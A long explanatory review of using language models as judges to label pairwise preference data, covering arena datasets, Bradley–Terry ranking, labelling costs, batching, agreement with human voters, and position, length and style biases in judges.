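# Labelling pairwise preferences with a language model at scale: cost, batching and judge bias

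## What a model judge does and what a label costs

A large language model can judge which of two answers to a prompt is better, and it usually gives reasons for its verdict. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, and the model is the judge. The verdict is a preference label, which records which answer was better or that the two tied. Developers need very large numbers of these labels to rank and train models. Human labelling is slow and expensive. A judge can label hundreds of thousands of pairs for a small fraction of the price, but researchers disagree about how far anyone should rely on the results.

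### One pair, one label

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints a typical pair of answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. One came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the other from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both are bulleted lists of seven items that cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One adds dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, while the other adds formal meetings and indirect speech. Neither answer is bad, and two sensible people could easily disagree about which is better. The labeller still has to settle on an outcome, and the result is one row in a table, with fields for the prompt, the two answers, the names of the models and the winner.

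### Where the pairs come from

An arena-style dataset is a large collection of such rows. The name comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in April 2023 (later renamed LMArena, and called Arena since January 2026). A visitor types any prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models that the platform picks. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it.

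Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten because a large and changing crowd will not share one grading scale, but anybody can say which of two answers they prefer. Their site shows closely matched models more often because their order is the least certain. The routine had changed little by November 2026, when Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* described the same blind vote, with new models for the next answer once the user has voted.

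LMSYS's first public release, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), came after three months and contained 33,000 conversations with votes, plus 3,000 expert labels on a fixed set of questions called MT-bench. Another set of over 55,000 conversations came out in May 2024, when LMSYS (2024) and the competition site Kaggle offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting how users would vote. The site had collected far more by then. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, and promised to release over 100,000 of them. The larger arena-human-preference-140k, from LMArena (2025), holds 140,000 votes on text conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Arena reported more than 82 million votes in June 2026, nearly 600 times as many as that set contains.

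Some rows in this set continue an earlier conversation, because users can carry on after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, it gives each side its own previous answer instead. About 70 percent of the votes are the first in their session, and one session ran to 118 votes. To relabel a later vote, a judge needs the earlier turns, which makes the call longer. Votes from one session also tend to come from one person, so the 140,000 rows contain fewer than 140,000 independent opinions. If the judge can only answer A, B or tie, the researcher has to count the "both bad" rows as ties or drop them.

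Some widely used datasets have the same format but no human voters. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 saw the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for every score. Comparing the scores gives 340,025 preference pairs. Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, which a judge ranked. Seven answers make 21 pairs, which gives the 3.8 million comparisons reported in The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

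Those totals make the model-labelled sets look better than they are. An arena vote records one decision about one pair, made by the person who asked the question. In Nectar, all 21 pairs for a prompt come from a single ranking, so one misplaced answer can mislabel up to six of them. The preferences are also the judge's, since no user said which answer was useful.

### One call to the judge

A judging call is a single request to a model that contains the instructions, the user's prompt, answer A and answer B, in that order. Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model should first write a short explanation and then give its verdict as A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. A program then looks for the bracketed letter, which is sometimes missing. In one test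 by Zheng and colleagues, between 1 and 4 percent of the replies from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were in the wrong format, though none of GPT-4's were.

The instructions also tell the model not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence the verdict, but order can still affect its judgment. On the Japan pair, GPT-4 described the first answer as more detailed and declared it the winner. When the researchers swapped the answers and asked again, GPT-4 described the other answer, now first, as more detailed.

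The remedy is a second call, identical to the first except that the answers change places. The letter A now stands for the other answer, so the program has to translate the second verdict before it compares the two. Call the answers X and Y:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins |
| B | A | Y wins |
| A | A | tie (the judge took first place both times) |
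| B | B | tie (the judge took second place both times) |
| C | anything | tie |
| anything | C | tie |

In what Zheng and colleagues call the conservative approach, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both presentation orders. This doubles the number of calls. It also records a tie both for pairs the judge rated as equal and for pairs where its verdict changed with the order. Storing both raw verdicts preserves this distinction without extra calls.

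The cheaper option is to make one call per pair, with the answers in random order. Any single label may be wrong because of position. Over thousands of pairs, these errors favour each model about equally, but they pull every win rate somewhat towards one half.

### From labels to strengths

To turn a pile of labels into a ranking, most arena work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference in strengths:

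P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

With equal strengths the chance is 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70 of 100 labels, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. The differences in strength that fit these results are ln(70/30), or 0.85, and ln(60/40), or 0.41. Adding them puts A ahead of C by 1.25, so A should beat C about 78 percent of the time, even though nobody has compared those two. The statistical model is appealing mostly because it allows this inference. Fifty competitors make 1,225 possible pairs, and a ranking does not need many labels on each.

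Real results never fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed outcomes most probable. One strength has to be fixed, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero, while LMArena uses its own scale and fixes an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114. Chiang and colleagues also allow outcomes between 0 and 1, so a tie can be counted as half a win.

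### What the labels are for

Ranking is one of the two main uses. LMArena released the code behind its leaderboard in December 2025, and a few lines of it turn the 140,000 public votes into a table of model ratings with confidence intervals.

The other use of preference pairs is training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard methods. In the first, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, until the preferred answers in the data get higher numbers than the rejected ones. This step uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the score of an answer in place of the strength of a competitor. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward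 model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves.

Arena's AutoEval system, introduced in 2026, combines these uses. A reward model trained on human votes generates votes on newly released models, and a ranking is ready in under an hour.

A ranking of models can still be correct when many labels are wrong, provided the errors affect all the models equally. Training is more sensitive to a judge's consistent biases. If a judge favors bullet points, a model trained on its labels can learn to use more of them.

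### Agreement and bias

The usual check on a judge is its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge and a human reference give the same label. The rate depends heavily on whether ties are counted. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with about 3,000 arena votes, the two agreed on 64 percent of pairs with ties included. With ties left out, they agreed on 87 percent of fewer than 2,000 pairs. Random guessing would score 33 percent with ties and 50 percent without. An agreement rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. It is also unrealistic to expect 100 percent agreement, since people disagree with each other about pairs like the Japanese one.

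The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. Researchers repeatedly discuss four biases. Position bias is favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is favouring a longer or more elaborate answer over one of equal quality. Style bias is favouring an answer for its formatting, such as headings and lists. Self-preference is favouring an answer that the judge or a related model wrote over one of equal quality.

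It is hard to show that a judge favours longer answers at equal quality, because longer answers are often better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the wordier answer tends to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in another set, PPE Best-of-K, but neither pattern proves a bias without an independent measure of quality. People respond to presentation too. When LMArena adjusted its leaderboard of human votes for length and formatting in 2024, the ranking changed. Self-preference is even harder to isolate because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. Position bias is easier to detect. Both calls compare the same two answers in swapped order, so a verdict that follows the position shows the bias without a human label.

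### What a label costs

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a little shorter than a word. They set one price for the tokens a model reads and another for the tokens it writes. The cost of a labelling job is then

pairs × orders × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are per call, and "orders" is 1 for a coin toss and 2 for the full swap.

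To compare ways of saving money, we can use a fixed example of 100,000 pairs, where the instructions are 500 tokens long, the user's prompt is 300, and each of the two answers is 600. Each call then takes 2,000 input tokens, so judging every pair takes 200 million tokens in one order, or 400 million in both. The answers make up 60 percent of the input. The instructions make up 25 percent, so 50 million tokens per order go to sending the same text with every call.

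The designer of the job has the most direct control over output. A bare verdict takes a few tokens, while a 200-token explanation before each verdict adds 20 million tokens per order. Judges that reason at length before answering can add many more.

The calls in the example are longer than early arena data would require. Chiang and colleagues measured averages of 95 tokens per prompt and 269 per response, so a call with the same instructions would come to about 1,130 input tokens. But the terms of the formula multiply, so jobs grow quickly. Cao and colleagues had only 50,013 pairs, about half as many as the example. They asked each of 21 judges about 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and ran every question in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

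### Three things called a batch

Most ways of cutting the labelling bill involve grouping the comparisons or choosing which ones to label. The word "batch" is confusing here because people use it for three unrelated things.

In a bulk job, a customer submits many separate requests together and gets the results back later at a discount. Each request still contains only one comparison, so there is no obvious reason for the labels to change. Packing puts several comparisons into a single prompt, and the number of comparisons in that prompt is the pack size, b. This avoids repeating the instructions for each comparison, but one comparison may affect the judge's verdict on another.

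When the budget does not cover every pair, a prioritising method picks some pairs to label, updates its estimates from those labels, and picks again. The pairs labelled between two updates make up one selection round. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, label a set of pairs, retrain a reward model on all the labels collected so far, and use its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next set.

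One project can use all three kinds of batching. It could split the 100,000 pairs into ten selection rounds of 10,000, pack five comparisons into each prompt, and submit each round as a bulk job of 2,000 prompts per presentation order. "Batch size" could then mean 10,000, 5 or 2,000, depending on whether it refers to the round, the prompt or the job.

### Three views of the labels

Some researchers hold that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, so its labels can be used without human labels. Others argue that a judge's errors are systematic, so buying more of its labels won't average them out. A third view is that the judge should label most of the pairs, with a small set of trusted human labels used to measure and correct its errors.

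## The case for labelling with a model alone

The case for using only model labels rests on two claims. A strong judge often agrees with people, and its labels are so cheap that a buyer can afford enough of them for random mistakes to cancel out. If both claims hold, paying for human votes is hard to justify. For this argument to work, the judge only has to be about as reliable as the voters it would replace, even if it lacks good taste.

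### Agreement with people

The classic comparison of GPT-4 with human judges is by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They wrote 80 two-turn questions for MT-bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85 percent of the time, while two human voters agreed 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. On the second turn, with ties included, they were 66 and 67 percent, so GPT-4 seems to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

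The 85 percent figure also excludes many of the hard cases. Dropping ties, including pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, reduced the number of comparisons from 1,343 to 859.

It sounds odd that a judge could agree with people more than they agree with each other, but simple arithmetic allows it. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each voter independently gives that view with probability p. Two voters agree when both give it or both miss it:

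agreement between voters = p² + (1 − p)²

If two voters agree 81 percent of the time, the probability p that a voter gives the majority view is about 0.89. A judge that gives the majority view with probability q agrees with a single voter with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If that agreement is 85 percent, q is about 0.94. Even a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual voters only 89 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty and the judge may make the same mistakes as the voters. Still, a consistent judge can agree with voters more often than they agree with each other, simply because comparing two people involves two noisy votes instead of one.

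Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70 percent when they were closely matched to nearly 100 percent when one was much better. This matters for arena-style data, which has many close matches. When a voter and GPT-4 disagreed, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. Voters called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 percent. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

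The judges have a bigger lead in a more recent comparison, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), in which models played both customer and assistant in hotel and restaurant bookings. For 175 pairs of conversations, two human annotators and two judges (Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini) chose the assistant that the customer would find more satisfying. Annotators agreed with the judges 59.0 percent of the time and with each other only 47.4 percent. Without ties, the figures were 76.3 and 65.1 percent. By the arithmetic above, a judge that always sided with the majority would score about 77 percent without ties, so these judges had almost no room to do better.

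The human benchmark was low, though, and the customers were simulated, so the labels were guesses about the feelings of people who didn't exist. Annotators also called 22 percent of pairs a tie, compared with 7.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and 0.6 percent for Gemma 4. The researchers point out that both annotators sided against a judge on only seven or eight of the 175 pairs, but the fairer base for comparison is the roughly 83 pairs on which the annotators gave the same answer.

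### The price of a label

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted OpenAI models to stand in for crowdworkers so that they could test training methods cheaply. A pool of 13 simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, and another human matched it 66 percent of the time. A thousand human labels cost $300, and a thousand simulated ones cost $12. For training, the researchers used a version that cost $6 per thousand labels, and they flipped a quarter of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

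They then ranked eleven systems using simulated feedback and again using human feedback. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Simulated labels did less well as a direct substitute for human labels in training. Human raters preferred the best model trained on human labels to a fixed reference model 55 percent of the time. The figure was 50 percent for a model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and 44 percent for the starting model. Training on GPT-4's labels therefore added about six points, compared with eleven for human labels.

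Training on a judge's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), by analogy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods performed comparably on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It also found that RLAIF could improve on ordinary supervised training even when the labeller was the same checkpoint as the model about to be trained. A model can apparently give itself useful feedback, perhaps because it is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

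The judge's price advantage has since grown. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than one cent. At those prices, labelling the example's 100,000 pairs would cost $100,000 or more with people and under $1,000 with the judge. Much of the change since 2023 comes from the higher price of human labels, as crowdworkers in Dubois and colleagues' experiment cost 30 cents a label. The textbook recommends trying AI feedback first, but predicts that larger projects will eventually add human data, which it describes as noisy but low in bias.

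### Buying more labels

Low prices matter because a buyer can make up for noisy labels with more of them. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer with probability e, whichever models wrote the answers. If model A deserves to win a share w of its comparisons, the labels will show

observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × w

With an error rate e of 0.2, a model that should win 60 percent of comparisons wins 56 percent, so its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to six. The standard error is about 5 points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. Detecting the six-point lead as reliably as the ten-point one takes (10/6)², or about 2.8, times as many labels. If each of the judge's labels cost one twenty-fifth as much as a human's, the larger set would still cost about one ninth as much as labels from a human who never made a mistake.

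Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested this kind of trade on hate speech, using comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Each label recorded whether a single comment was hostile to immigrants, not which of two answers was better, so the result may not carry over to preferences. GPT-5.2 produced 24,774 training labels for about $29. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, so $44 bought 530.

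The researchers trained small classifiers on the labels and scored them against human majority votes using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both classes equal weight. They built the classifiers on four pretrained text encoders. On three of these, classifiers trained on the larger, model-labelled set scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher than those trained on the smaller set, and on the fourth the scores were about equal. On the same three encoders, they also scored higher than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels that cost $316, but on the fourth they scored lower (0.718 against 0.740).

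The number of labels explains less of this success than the 47-to-1 ratio suggests. With 3,800 labels from each source, GPT-5.2 already did about as well as people or better. Increasing its labels to 24,774 raised the score by 0.011 to 0.028 on three encoders and lowered it by 0.018 on the fourth. The wording of the prompt made at least as much difference. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. At 3,800 labels, this beat a single overall question by 0.018 to 0.050 on every encoder. A buyer with a limited budget should probably improve the prompt before paying for more labels.

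### Labels for single traits

A narrower question can also help when the labels concern pairs. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a toolkit that asks a model which of two answers shows more of a particular trait, such as politeness, confidence or verbosity. Comparing these labels with people's votes on the same pairs shows which traits the votes favour. The measure is

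strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers, and agreement is how often the vote then goes to the answer with more of it. Strength runs from −1 to 1. If one answer is clearly more verbose in 60 percent of pairs, and voters choose it in 64 percent of those, the strength is about 0.17.

To check the model annotator, two of the researchers labelled 101 arena pairs for ten traits without seeing its choices. They first decided whether a trait applied to the pair and then which answer showed more of it. When both thought a trait applied, they chose the same answer 88 percent of the time, averaged over the traits. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelling each pair once, also agreed with their combined choice 88 percent of the time. Collecting several labels and requiring them to be unanimous raised the agreement to 95 percent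 but tripled the cost.

Agreement varied widely by trait, which the average does not show. Gemini matched the humans on 95 percent of choices about verbosity but only 64 percent of those about factual correctness, where the two humans had agreed with each other on 90 percent. The sample is small, but a buyer of preference labels would presumably care more about correctness than verbosity.

### Human votes as the standard

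Defenders of model labels can also point out that human votes, the standard critics hold these labels to, have their own biases. When Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11).

They also examined MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same conversations. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Replacing the experts with the model would have strengthened this preference, while replacing the non-experts would hardly have changed it.

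Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a different bias, towards answers that agree with the user. A model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 12,759 Chatbot Arena pairs, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent of the time, a gap of 8.6 points, and the rest were level. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic, the gap was 10.6 points.

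Many of these gaps come from cases where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly, so they don't show that voters simply like flattery. Answers that wrongly agreed with the user had a net advantage of only 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 in HH-RLHF. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. A third dataset, whose annotators came from five countries and were asked in a different way, had an overall gap of just 1.5 points. The preferences researchers measure therefore depend a good deal on whom they ask and how.

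The evidence against human votes itself comes from model graders, and these often disagreed with each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two more models. On the 14,201 pairs that all three models graded, any two gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, if either, only 54 to 61 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41. The gap was still in the same direction with all three graders, at 8.6 to 10.2 points for Chatbot Arena and 7.1 to 10.6 points for HH-RLHF.

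The three graders often disagreed over single pairs but reached similar totals, as we would expect if errors average out over many labels. But the same pattern could appear if all three misjudged agreeableness in the same way. The researchers did check their main grading method against people, and it matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples.

Criticising human votes also weakens the case for model labels, because the main evidence that model judges are reliable is their agreement with those votes. If the votes are a poor guide to quality, a high agreement rate is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable.

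### The assumption about errors

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. It then matters how closely the two probabilities match and how any bias in the model's preferences affects later training.

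The case for using model labels alone depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to what the labels are meant to measure. If the labels are used to rank models, the errors must be unrelated to which model wrote the better answer, and if they are used for training, the errors must be unrelated to any feature that a model could learn to produce more often. An agreement rate alone can't show that the errors meet these conditions.

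Asking the same judge to label a pair again doesn't help much. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt. This consistency is useful, but it means that GPT-4 will usually repeat a mistake when it sees the same pair again. Its errors have to cancel across different pairs, and they will only if they fall evenly on the models being compared.

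Some evidence suggests that errors aren't always spread evenly. In Hakimi and colleagues' hate-speech data, every combination of model and prompt flagged more comments about border control than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash to relabel their comparisons of AI models. For a single trait, this typically shifted the difference in strength between two model families by around 0.1, and in one case by 0.54. They couldn't tell whether the annotators favoured their own model families or just interpreted the traits differently.

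## The case that judge errors are systematic

Buying more labels reduces only random errors. Suppose two models are equally good, so each should win half of their comparisons, but the judge's bias raises one model's win rate to 53 percent. With 100 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 63 percent, which includes the true value of 50 percent. With 10,000 labels, it narrows to about 52 to 54 percent and excludes the true value, so the extra labels make the buyer more confident in a wrong result.

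### How much bias a high agreement rate allows

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how large such an error can be for a judge with a given agreement rate. They define judge bias as the win rate that the judge gives a model minus the win rate that the model deserves. Let b be the deserved win rate, p the chance that the judge is right when the model deserves to win, and q the chance that it is right when the model deserves to lose. Then

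judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

agreement rate r = pb + q(1 − b)

The first term of the bias counts wins that the judge wrongly gave the model, and the second counts wins that it wrongly withheld. Together these mistakes account for a fraction 1 − r of all comparisons. If the two kinds are equally common, they cancel and the bias is zero. If every mistake goes the same way, the bias is 1 − r, either for the model or against it.

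GPT-4's 85 percent agreement rate on MT-bench leaves 15 percent of comparisons wrong. Suppose model A should win 64 percent of its comparisons and model B 36 percent. If all the judge's mistakes about A go against it, A's win rate falls to 49 percent. If all its mistakes about B go in B's favour, B's rises to 51 percent. This reverses the ranking, even though the judge was right 85 percent of the time about each model. The correct order is guaranteed only when the gap is more than 2(1 − r), where r is the agreement rate, which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99 percent.

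This is a worst case, and real judges usually do much better. It requires the judge to make opposite mistakes about the two models, whereas a bias that is the same for every model leaves the ranking unchanged. Dubois and colleagues' simulated annotators ranked systems almost exactly as people did, despite an agreement rate of only 65 percent. The worst case still shows that the agreement rate alone can't rule out a bad ranking, so a buyer also needs evidence about where the errors fall.

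Dorner and colleagues also describe a worst case in which better models get lower marks. In their example, a judge's own answers are the marking key for a test of yes-or-no questions. The judge is right on 80 percent of the questions, and every model it marks is right on all of those and some others. A model that is right on 90 percent of the questions matches the key on 90 percent, because it shares the judge's mistakes on the remaining tenth. A model that is right on 95 percent matches on only 85 percent, and a perfect model on 80 percent. The effect is weaker with real models. When the researchers used Llama-3 70B's answers to mark the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

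Raw agreement also overstates how well judges perform, because some of it comes from chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-bench. The judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of that gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

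### Preferences that repeat

A judge's disagreements with other judges look more like stable preferences than noise. Cao and colleagues asked their judges which of two answers was better overall and which showed more of each quality. They excluded two judges with severe position bias. When any two of the other 19 picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. For example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all of them found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful.

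The researchers then fitted weights for how much each quality counted towards each judge's overall choices. Weights from separate halves of the same judge's data matched closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Collecting more labels from either model would produce labels that reflect the same weights.

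Judges disagree about facts as well as priorities. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time. Many of the pairs have no objectively right verdict, so a stable preference is an error only relative to some standard, such as the votes of the people the labels are supposed to represent.

Repeating the same question does not expose a judge's stable preference for one position, because a judge that always picked the first answer would pass any test of repeatability. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the most repeatable they tested and also had the strongest position bias.

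### Position bias

An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders should pick the response shown first as often as the one shown second. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for one position differed from 50% on MT-bench. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3.

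*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated position bias by giving judges two identical answers and letting them call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. All five judges scored within 0.04 of zero, and Soumik concluded that position bias had become negligible. But one of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Norman and colleagues found to be 12.5 points off on real pairs. Identical answers probably make the test too easy, because the judge only has to detect that the texts match. Position matters more when the answers differ and neither is obviously better.

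A judge can also have no position bias on average but still give unstable verdicts, if it favours the first position on half of the pairs and the second on the rest. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports how often each of four judges picked the same position in both orders, and therefore a different summary each time. Without the option of a tie, the rate across 1,200 pairs ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50 percent expected from random verdicts.

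The direction of position bias can change between tasks, even for the same judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs of summaries, choosing the second position both times on 273 of them and the first position both times on 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model leaned towards the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times on 794 pairs in the summary test and the first position both times on one. Yet in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that it had almost no preference for either position when comparing lists of factual statements. A correction measured on one task could therefore make verdicts worse on another. Swapping the order of the pairs being labelled avoids this problem, which makes position bias the least worrying of the five.

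### Length bias

To separate length from content, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. A judge that assesses only content should call a tie or prefer the shorter version. As a check, 25 other pairs matched a full answer with a copy cut to about 40 percent of its length, so that the longer one was better. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88 percent of the time, but their verdicts differed on the padded pairs. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share against it.

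| Judge | Longer, no new facts | Formatted, same content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error on length can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's preference for brevity may be due to chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. Switching from one judge to the other would noticeably change how much the labels favour longer or shorter responses.

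Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred a version with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to a plain version with the same content. It penalised obvious filler, so its bias seems to be towards apparent substance more than word count.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a test of how often a bias overturns a correct verdict. A model rewrites human-labelled pairs so that the worse answer gains the feature under test and the better one loses it. A stronger model then checks that the better answer is still better, and the researchers drop the pairs that fail. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

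For length, this share ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73.8 percent for Auto-J-13B, a small model trained specifically to judge. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were in between, at 22.5 and 30.5 percent.

These scores overstate the bias of the better judges because they count every verdict that changes from right to wrong, including random changes. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percent of its 4,504 verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of over 21 percent.

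Norman and colleagues provide the main evidence against length bias. They found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge they tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest length preference in Soumik's data. The controlled pairs are better evidence because they hold the content fixed. Longer answers are often better, so even a fair judge should favour them somewhat in ordinary pairs, which makes a correlation this close to zero surprising.

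Whether a judge's preference for longer answers does harm depends on the data. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of pairs with trusted human labels. On the natural pairs, the judge picked the longer answer 55 percent of the time, and the longer answer was right 56 percent of the time. On one group of pairs with deliberately misleading answers, the judge picked the longer answer 40 percent of the time, although the longer answer was right only 13 percent of the time. An audit that used only the natural pairs would have missed this bias.

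### Style bias

To isolate style, Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, and showed the markdown version in both positions to remove any effect of order. All five judges preferred markdown, with scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was by far the largest of the three biases for every judge except Llama, and the only one with a consistent direction.

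Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. Soumik therefore asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the model judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, close to the human figure. The human sample is too small to measure the gap precisely, but for the most biased judge it was 40 points.

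JudgeBiasBench reports a similar effect, which it calls "beauty bias". Attractive formatting on the worse answer overturned between 12.2 percent (Kimi-K2) and 61.9 percent (Auto-J-13B) of a judge's correct verdicts. The benchmark also tests other surface features, such as citations of impressive sources. Adding such citations to the worse answer overturned 3.1 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts but 62.5 percent of those from Prometheus-7B, another small model built for judging.

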